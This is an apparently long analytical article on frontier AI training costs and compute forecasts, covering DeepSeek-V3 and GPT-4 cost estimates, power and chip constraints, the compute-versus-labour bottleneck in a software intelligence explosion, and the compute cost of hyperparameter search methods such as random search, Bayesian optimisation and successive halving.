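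The figure is plausible, because the utilisation it implies is unsurprising either way it is measured. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That implies pretraining utilisation of 35%, measured against the chip's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, and utilisation was about 23% against the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use for the H800.

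According to the report, the $5.6 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff, and the $2 is an assumed rental price per GPU-hour. Buying the 2,048 chips in the cluster DeepSeek used would have cost far more than $5.6 million. Many people still read the figure as the cost of developing the model, or even of catching up with American companies.

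Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the experiments cost. Cottier and colleagues' median factor of 2.2 would bring the total compute cost to about $12 million. If final runs made up 10–23% of DeepSeek's research compute spending, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the total would be roughly $25–58 million. These shares come from other companies and cover many models at once, so they give only a rough idea of how far the published figure could be from the full cost.

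DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million is also not directly comparable with GPT-4's $40 million, which is an ownership estimate. On the rental basis that DeepSeek used, GPT-4 might have cost nearer $80 million. But GPT-4 also took more than six times as much compute, which accounts for a large part of the difference. DeepSeek-V3's run was cheap mainly because it was fairly small and used newer chips. The experiments that the $5.6 million excludes probably help explain how DeepSeek got such a good model from so little compute.

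### Why cost grows more slowly than compute

Cottier and colleagues found that the ownership cost of the final run grew 2.4× a year from 2016 to the end of 2023 for models that ranked in the top ten by training compute. The first version of their paper used 45 models and gave a 95% interval of 2.0–3.1×. The current version uses 41 models and gives a 90% interval of 2.0–2.9×. Rental costs grew at almost the same rate, 2.5× a year, so the choice between ownership and rental cost affects the estimate for a single model much more than it affects the trend.

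Training compute grew about four- to fivefold a year over roughly the same period. Cost grew more slowly because each dollar bought more computation:

growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in FLOP per dollar

Among the largest models, GPU-hours grew about 2.6× a year, close to the growth rate of cost. The price of a GPU-hour therefore stayed roughly level, while the chips became about 1.4× as fast each year.

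Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gives a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5× a year. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, attribute both rates to Epoch AI and date the 2.4× rate from 2016 and the 3.5× rate from 2020. The dashboard gives no interval or method for the 3.5× rate, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's other estimates. If training compute grows 5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, costs grow about 3.4× a year.

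The starting date probably explains much of the difference between the two rates, as Epoch AI's cost estimates for individual models suggest:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | Cost per 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10^20 | $600,000 | $920,000 |
| OpenAI Five | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 | $4 million | $60,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | $6,500 |
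| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $1,900 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $1,300 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | $1,000 |

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, cost far more per FLOP than the language models that followed, so a cost trend that starts in 2016 is flatter because it includes them. Cost grew by 2.4× a year from OpenAI Five to Grok 4, and by 2.9× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The second rate is still below 3.5×, but the compute record also grew more slowly between GPT-3 and Grok 4 than the fitted trend, at a little over 4× a year compared with 5×.

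The older growth rate is also lower because it includes models trained on Google's chips. Gemini Ultra, for example, took more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 but cost less, because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's markup and its chips had already lost about half their value. The rate rises to about 3× a year without these models, whose chip costs Cottier and colleagues had to estimate.

For projections, 3.5× is the more consistent choice if compute keeps growing fivefold a year. A forecaster who expects slower compute growth needs a lower rate. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, assumes that a frontier run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and that compute then grows only 2.5× a year. The projected cost in 2030 depends far more on compute growth than on how fast the cost per FLOP falls. With the paper's 2.5× growth, a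 run would cost about $18 billion if the cost per FLOP falls by 25% a year, or $38 billion if a memory shortage limits the fall to 10%. With fivefold growth and the same 25% fall, it would cost nearly $300 billion.

### When runs reach a billion dollars

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4:

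$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The projected cost in 2027 is about $560 million if costs grow 2.0× a year and $2.9 billion if they grow 3.1×. The starting figure is also uncertain, and if the estimate of GPT-4's cost is off by a factor of three, the 2027 projection is off by the same factor.

So far the projection looks slightly low. It implies about $300 million for a model released when Grok 4 came out, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million. Starting from that estimate, costs would have reached $1 billion around May 2026 if they grew 2.4× a year, or around February if they grew 3.5×. No public estimate shows a run that expensive. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the record in Epoch AI's data had grown only about tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026. But most recent closed models have no compute estimate, so a billion-dollar run could easily be missing from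 the data.

Cottier and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected costs to rise sooner than the historical trend suggested. In an April 2024 interview with the *New York Times*, he forecast that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the following two years.

The $1 billion forecast for 2024 was probably too high for final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all the final runs behind the models it released that year, so by that estimate no single run came close to $1 billion. Grok 4 came closer a year later. The $10 billion forecast looks further off, since the highest public estimate is about a twentieth of that. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for frontier training in 2026 and projections of $1–3 billion per model for late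 2027.

Cottier and colleagues took Amodei to mean the cost of using the hardware for one run, but he may have meant the cost of buying it. In that case, his figure of $1 billion in 2024 was only modestly above the $800 million they estimate for GPT-4's cluster, and his forecast would look reasonable.

The same ambiguity affects longer-range forecasts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, and considered a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. Such a run would cost $200 billion at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, or about $27 billion if performance per dollar keeps improving by 1.49× a year for five years. Belfield also mentions cumulative investment of hundreds of billions, which is compatible with the $27 billion figure because the developer would have to pay for the data centre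 and its chips long before using them up.

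## Forecasting from supply, budgets and experiments

Extending a trend to 2030 doesn't account for whether anyone can build the data centres it would require. Other forecasts start from the chips, electricity, construction time and money that developers would need. Forecasters then have to estimate how much of the total compute would go into a single training run, because developers also need chips to run experiments and serve users.

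### Power, chips and data

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examines whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The study estimates how large a run each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
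|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches the speed of one Nvidia H100. The latency limit arises because each update to a model depends on the previous one, so a run of a given length can fit only a limited number of updates.

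Epoch AI expects power to run short first, followed by chips. To estimate how much power a run in 2030 would need, it started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, or 27 MW in total. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

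27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

On the supply side, it assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW, and that non-AI uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company could use 26% of this for one training run, it would have about 8 GW, slightly more than the run needs.

The ranges are very wide. For power across several sites, the upper end is 100 times the lower end. The study also leaves open whether anyone will invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. A later report, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, again found continued growth feasible. According to the report, the most credible reasons for a break in the trend are changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and substantial automation of research, which could speed up growth.

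### The best length for a run

Epoch AI finds that training time grew about 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3–1.5×) across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. This growth can't continue for long, because a very long run commits the developer to chips and algorithms that will be out of date by the time it ends.

A simple model gives the best length. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and chooses when to start. If it waits, it gets better chips and algorithms but has less time to use them. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of T years achieves progress proportional to:

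T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3× a year and the improvement in hardware performance per dollar at 1.35×, so:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40

1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval for the best training run length is wide, at 6.1–14.2 months, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The best length would be about 12 months if algorithmic progress were 2× a year, and just under 6 months if it were 6×. On the current trend, training runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

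If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. Epoch AI also thinks they can add new chips partway through a run, which would make the limit on run length fairly flexible.

Better hyperparameter search would shorten the optimal training run only if it kept raising g, the rate of algorithmic progress. A one-off improvement leaves g unchanged, so it gives developers no lasting reason to wait.

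### Construction takes longer at larger scales

Developers who want more compute must also wait for it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the delay between planning a project and deploying the resulting model at different levels of investment:

| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
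| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI argues that investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once, because the returns are so uncertain. They will probably pay for about a tenfold increase, see how much money the resulting products make and then decide on the next one. If each tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, growth slows. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that figure was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

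The extra year per tenfold increase is a judgement based on examples. The same article elsewhere mentions eight months and describes four months as plausible. Counterexamples include xAI's Colossus data centre, which took only 122 days to build.

The slowdown had not clearly begun by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

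### How the split changes the largest run

To get from total compute to one run, forecasters multiply by a series of shares:

largest run = world's chips × developer's share × share used for the run × running time × speed × utilisation

In its 2030 study, Epoch AI assumed the largest company would have 33% of the AI power capacity and use up to 80% of that for training, which gives the 26% above. For chips, it assumed one developer would own 10–40% and again use about 80% of them for training. The 80% comes from a rule of thumb that developers should use about as much compute to serve a model as to train it. The reasoning seems to be that the models in use were trained a year earlier with a quarter of the compute, so current training takes four times as much compute as serving users. Neither calculation includes a separate share for experiments.

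Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, does include experiments. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, and it projects the training runs of a fictional leading company. One of its models, Agent-1, trains from July 2025 to February 2026. Dean assumes that the world has 18 million H100-equivalents during this period, that the company uses 9% of them and that 40% of those are for training:

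18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

650,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.3 utilisation × 2.1 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^27 FLOP

The supply figures have held up well. Dean's figures imply 1.6 million H100-equivalents for the leading company, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at around 20 million.

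The 40% has much weaker support. Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". For 2025, it assigns 40% of compute to training, 20% to synthetic data, 5% to experiments and 30% to serving users, with the rest going to research automation and monitoring. Other estimates give experiments much more. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts training, experiments and serving users at roughly a third each. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs take only 10–23% of research compute spending. With everything else in Dean's calculation held fixed, the choice of split gives very different runs:

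| Assumed split | Share for the run | H100-equivalents | Size of run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's split | 40% | 650,000 | 4 × 10^27 |
| Equal thirds | 33% | 540,000 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| Half for research, 23% of it for final runs | 11.5% | 190,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Half for research, 10% of it for final runs | 5% | 80,000 | 5 × 10^26 |

The largest figure is eight times the smallest, a gap equal to more than 15 months of growth at fivefold a year. The smallest matches the compute estimate for Grok 4, but this is weak evidence because so many other models have no estimate. The smallest figure may also be too low for a single run, because Denain and Wu's shares are yearly averages and a developer can put most of its chips on one run for a few months.

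The split also determines how much a more efficient hyperparameter search could change the forecast. Suppose search uses a fifth of experiment compute, a new method halves that compute, and the developer moves all the savings to the final run. With Dean's 5% for experiments, this frees half a percentage point of total compute and the run grows by about 1%. In the last row of the table, experiments take up to 45% of total compute. At 45%, the same method frees 4.5 points and nearly doubles the run.

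Developers can also keep up with the trend by giving training a larger share of their compute. Epoch AI expects that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if total compute grows more slowly. How long it works depends on the share they start with. If spending on compute grows 2.2× a year and each dollar buys about 1.5× as much compute as the year before, total compute grows about 3.3× a year. Training runs that get 1.4× longer every year cover most of the gap between that and fivefold growth. Once runs stop getting longer, the largest run's share of compute has to grow by about half each year. A developer that starts at 40% would need more than 90% after two years, leaving almost nothing for experiments or users, while one that starts at 10% would need only 23%.

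### Experiments as an input to research

In these forecasts, compute used for experiments simply reduces the size of the largest run. But experiments also help developers find better algorithms, and economists model this with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs produces. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard one. With a multiplier s added for search efficiency, it is:

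speed of progress = [½ (s × E)^ρ + ½ L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is experiment compute and L is research labour, done by people or AI systems. E, L and s all equal 1 today. The equal weights are an assumption.

The number ρ describes how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is above zero, the two are substitutes, and enough good researchers can make up for any shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If ρ is below zero, they are complements. Extra researchers then help less and less, because they are waiting for the same chips, and progress can never exceed a certain speed however many there are. With today's experiment compute, Forethought calculates these limits:

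| ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | no limit |

More efficient search raises s, which has the same effect as adding chips. If search takes up a fifth of experiment compute and a new method halves the compute it needs, s rises to 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. If search needed no compute at all, s would still rise only to 1.25.

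At today's balance of labour and compute, raising s to 1.11 speeds up progress by about 5%. The gain approaches 11% when compute is the bottleneck. With ρ at −0.2, for example, the speed limit rises from 32× to about 36×. If labour and compute are substitutes and labour is abundant, the gain shrinks towards zero. Efficient search therefore helps a developer most when it has plenty of researchers but too few chips.

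### Trying to measure the bottleneck

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well labour and compute substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, and Whitfill and Wu measured how much more compute per employee the companies used in response. They expressed this as the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. Compute and labour are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

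They got 2.58, which suggests that researchers can replace compute quite easily. Then they repeated the analysis on the assumption that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models:

near-frontier experiments = x × experiment compute ÷ training compute

x measures how much a developer can learn from small runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

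The data can't show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and none includes a direct measurement of experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu set it to a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu instead estimate that experiments cost at least three times as much as final runs.

Using the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio were constant, but it could seriously distort them if the true ratio changed. Whitfill and Wu fix both the ratio and x, and so assume that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

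Better hyperparameter search is one way to raise x. A one-off increase would give developers more useful experiments without changing the elasticity.

### Whether experiments must grow with the frontier

The argument about substitutability is mostly about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute could stop this early. Labour and capital in US manufacturing have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI estimates that complementarity this strong would end the acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold.

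Forethought considers factories a poor guide to AI research. Studies of manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research could also become smarter and faster. They could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop them early where possible. Multi-fidelity search saves compute in the last two ways, so efficient search is one way labour can substitute for chips. Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers. It gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

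As algorithms improve, developers can also run more experiments at a given level of capability with the same chips. Sceptics object that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that these need more compute as the largest models grow. Forethought replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, but algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed as a result.

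This reply is weaker than it looks, because each developer cares about how many experiments it can run itself. Suppose a developer used to spend $1 million on a final run and $500,000 on experiments, enough for 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size. If it now spends $100 million and $50 million, it can still run 500 at the same fraction, even if fewer developers can afford to. The number falls only if the cost of final runs has grown faster than the developer's own experiment budget, and nobody has published the figures needed to check that.

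According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), small experiments might not be enough because developers need to test whether an algorithm still works at larger scale. Some innovations, such as the Transformer architecture behind modern language models, bring bigger gains as compute increases, so a small test could miss a good idea. Epoch AI notes that even Chinese developers with far less compute than OpenAI spend more on experiments than on final runs. That fits the view that experiments are hard to avoid, but it doesn't show how large each one has to be.

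Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast x can grow. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and experiment compute grows 3.3×, developers must get about 1.5 times as much from each unit of experiment compute every year to keep the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The search method that raised s to 1.11 would provide about three months of that improvement.

### If compute growth slows

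Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the bottleneck argument to its limit by assuming that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. In their model:

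growth in time horizon = k × (growth in training compute + (λ ÷ β) × growth in experiment compute)

Growth rates here are continuous. The constant k measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, λ measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiment compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

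They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For systems that succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

Only part of this is based on measurement. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and tested the link between compute and time horizon on two families of open models. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, though the relationship flattened for the largest models. They assumed the fixed split and the absence of labour.

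The starting trend also looks out of date. The paper uses a doubling time of seven months, but METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimates 89 days since 2024. Faster compute growth can't explain most of the difference. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon had grown at about the same rate, so fourfold yearly growth in compute would shorten the doubling time only to about six months. Either time horizons now respond more strongly to compute than they did, or something else is also contributing, such as AI systems that help with the research.

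In this model, efficient search has the same effect as extra experiment compute, so raising s to 1.11 once is equivalent to adding 11% more chips for experiments. If experiment compute grows fivefold a year, the developer would add that much in 24 days anyway. If search used no compute at all, the gain would equal about seven weeks of that growth. Search would have to keep improving every year to have a larger effect on the forecast.

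### When AI systems do the research

Labour returns to the model in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help find further improvements. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

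a + b × c > 1

The letters a, b and c each give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements is a, which is well below 1 in traditional industries because ideas get harder to find. The effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability is b, and the effect of capability on the rate of improvement is c.

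A shortage of experiment compute would lower c. If capable AI systems and experiments are strong complements, each gain in capability adds less once there are too few chips to test new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues also discuss shortages of human labour, data, training compute and the compute needed to run AI researchers.

Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. From the speedups AI engineers report, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold, but they say it has been increasing recently.

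Both numbers are uncertain. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the nine authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates of the returns to AI research rest on weak data. Those estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration, and the post recommends targeted experiments to narrow the range.

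In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a one-off improvement in hyperparameter search would speed up progress without making it more likely to sustain itself. Progress would be more likely to sustain itself if each generation of AI systems chose experiments better than the last, because the savings would then grow with capability and raise c. To estimate how much experiments limit progress, outsiders would need to know how developers divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish this breakdown, which would also replace the guesses in forecasts such as Dean's.

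## How many runs a search needs in theory

A search for good hyperparameters becomes cheaper if it tries fewer settings or uses less compute on each. A trial is one training run made to test one set of hyperparameters, whether or not it runs to the end. A full-run equivalent is the compute of one complete run of the model being tuned:

search cost in full-run equivalents = compute used by all trials ÷ compute of one complete run

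Ten trials that each stop a tenth of the way through use as much compute as one full run, so together they count as one full-run equivalent. Forecasting research compute requires the number of full-run equivalents, but a log of runs gives the number of trials.

### Grid search and random search

In a grid search, the developer picks several values for each hyperparameter and trains a model with every combination. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. With five values each, two hyperparameters require 25 trials, four require 625 and six require 15,625. If each of the 625 trials were a complete pretraining run of Olmo 3 32B, the search would take about 610 million GPU-hours, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) discusses a type of neural network with 32 hyperparameters.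 Trying just two values of each would require more than four billion trials.

Grids waste most of their trials because only a few hyperparameters matter much for any one problem. If a developer has nine trials to tune the learning rate and one other hyperparameter, and only the learning rate matters, a three-by-three grid tests three learning rates three times each, while nine random combinations test nine different learning rates. Bergstra and Bengio analysed networks with seven hyperparameters and found that between one and four of them had much effect, depending on the data set. The learning rate always mattered, but which of the others mattered varied, so nobody could have designed the right grid in advance.

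The number of random trials needed follows from a short calculation. If a fraction p of the search space is good, each random trial misses it with probability 1 − p, so:

chance of at least one good trial in T = 1 − (1 − p)^T

Bergstra and Bengio use this formula with a target that covers 1% of the space. With 59 trials, there is a 95% chance that at least one lands in the best 5%, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048. The same chance takes 29 trials for the best 10% and 299 for the best 1%. The number of hyperparameters doesn't appear in the formula, so these counts are the same for two hyperparameters as for 200.

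This guarantee is relative to the search space, so even the best 5% of settings may be poor if the developer chose bad ranges. The number of hyperparameters also matters again when the target is a level of performance rather than a rank. Suppose a good model needs every hyperparameter to be in the correct half of its range. With two hyperparameters, a quarter of the space qualifies, and 11 trials give a 95% chance of finding a good setting. The same chance takes 95 trials with five hyperparameters and 3,067 with ten.

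Bergstra and Bengio ran into this problem with the 32-hyperparameter networks. On three of eight data sets, 128 random trials produced a worse model than earlier researchers had found with an average of 41 trials, combining manual tuning and grid search. They concluded that the best regions were too small for random trials to find reliably.

The formula also assumes that the developer can identify the best of the 59 trials, which is hard when several score almost the same. Each trial has to be a complete run, and 59 pretraining runs of Olmo 3 32B would cost about $115 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

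### Choosing the next trial with a model

Unlike random search, Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts the loss for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, give its prediction for a new setting x:

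mean = kᵀ (K + ζI)⁻¹ y

variance = κ(x, x) − kᵀ (K + ζI)⁻¹ k

Here y lists the results so far, k lists how similar x is to each setting already tried, and K holds the similarities among those settings. The function κ measures similarity, I is the identity matrix, and ζ allows for noise in the results.

With a single trial and a similarity scale that runs up to 1, the formulas reduce to:

mean = k × y ÷ (1 + ζ)

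variance = 1 − k² ÷ (1 + ζ)

A trial improves the surrogate's predictions mainly for nearby settings. Suppose the trial's loss was 0.10 lower than expected and there is no noise. For a setting with a similarity of 0.9, the surrogate lowers its predicted loss by 0.09, and the variance falls by 81%. For a setting with a similarity of 0.1, it lowers the predicted loss by only 0.01, and the variance falls by 1%.

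An acquisition function then scores every candidate by how useful it would be to try. A common choice is expected improvement, which Falkner, Klein and Hutter (2018), in *BOHB*, write as:

EI(x) = ∫ max(0, α − f(x)) dp(f | D)

α is the lowest loss so far, f(x) is the unknown loss at x, and p(f | D) is the surrogate's distribution over possible losses given the data D. The formula averages the possible improvements and counts a worse result as zero. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral works out to:

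EI = (α − μ) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (α − μ) ÷ σ

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and φ(z) is the height of its curve there.

Suppose the best loss so far is 2.50. One candidate has a predicted loss of 2.48 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is almost certainly a small improvement. Another has a predicted loss of 2.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Expected improvement is 0.020 for the safe candidate and 0.031 for the uncertain one, so the developer trains the uncertain one next, even though its predicted loss is worse than the current best. The developer then adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and repeats.

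Using earlier results to choose the next trial saves runs because a bad result lowers the priority of nearby settings and a good one raises it. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) found random search unreliable for one kind of network with many hyperparameters, and got much better results when it chose trials by expected improvement. There is no general count comparable to random search's 59 trials, because the saving depends on how smoothly the loss varies with the settings.

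The saving shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. If a trial is informative about settings within a tenth of the range on either side, it covers 20% of the space with one hyperparameter, 4% with two and 0.006% with six. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Hyperband* that, without further assumptions, the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions for both Bayesian optimisation and random search. They considered the standard methods of the time little better than random search in high dimensions. Methods that assume only a few dimensions matter can do better, but the developer has to guess how many.

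Noise makes each trial less informative. If ζ = 1, results vary as much from run to run as they do between settings, and a trial only halves the variance even at the setting it tested. Repeating trials helps but uses more compute. When Falkner and colleagues tuned a reinforcement learning method, they trained each setting up to nine times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

The method works less well with parallel workers because it is sequential. A developer who runs 60 trials one at a time can refit the surrogate after each one. With 60 workers, all the trials start before any result is in, and the search is no better than random. Some techniques spread parallel trials out, but each trial is still chosen using fewer results. On one of Falkner and colleagues' benchmarks, 32 workers reached a target about 15 times as fast as one worker, so they used about twice as much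 worker time in total.

### Successive halving

The other way to save compute is to stop bad trials early. Successive halving trains many settings briefly, keeps the best ones, trains those for longer and repeats until one is left. Despite the name, developers often keep a third each round instead of half. A standard example in Li and colleagues' Hyperband paper starts with 81 settings and measures budgets in units of 1/81 of a full run:

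| Round | Settings | Budget for each | Cost if trials restart | Cost if trials resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 | 54 |
| Total | | | 405 | 297 |

Each round has a third as many settings as the last and gives each of them three times the budget, so every round uses 81 units, or one full-run equivalent. The whole search uses 5 full-run equivalents, compared with 81 for training every setting to the end. If survivors resume from saved checkpoints instead of restarting, each later round uses 54 units, and the total falls to 297 units, or 3.7 full-run equivalents.

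With the same compute, equal to five full runs, random search could complete only five trials, which have a 23% chance of including a setting from the best 5%. The 81 settings that successive halving starts with have a 98% chance. But successive halving must also keep such a setting through four rounds of elimination, and the formula for random search doesn't account for the risk of losing it.

In general, each round of the search uses as much compute as one full run. A search that keeps a third of its settings each round needs only one more round to handle three times as many settings. A search over 243 settings, each starting with 1/243 of a full run, uses as much compute as 6 full runs. In practice, every trial also takes time to load the model and measure its loss, and this overhead eventually makes very short trials inefficient.

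Li and colleagues explain when early elimination is safe. They assume that a setting's loss partway through training lies within some distance of its final loss, and that this distance shrinks as training continues. Two settings are certain to be in the right order once the distance is less than half the gap between their final losses. If the distance is 0.9 divided by the number of units of training, a search can distinguish settings whose final losses differ by 0.2 after about nine units each, but it needs about 90 units each when they differ by 0.02.

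Eliminating bad settings takes little compute, and most of the compute goes to separating the good ones. An ideal strategy would train each setting just long enough to distinguish it from the best. Li and colleagues show that successive halving needs only a modest multiple of that ideal budget. Training every setting equally would mean giving each one as much compute as it takes to distinguish the best from the second best.

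### Hedging over the starting budget

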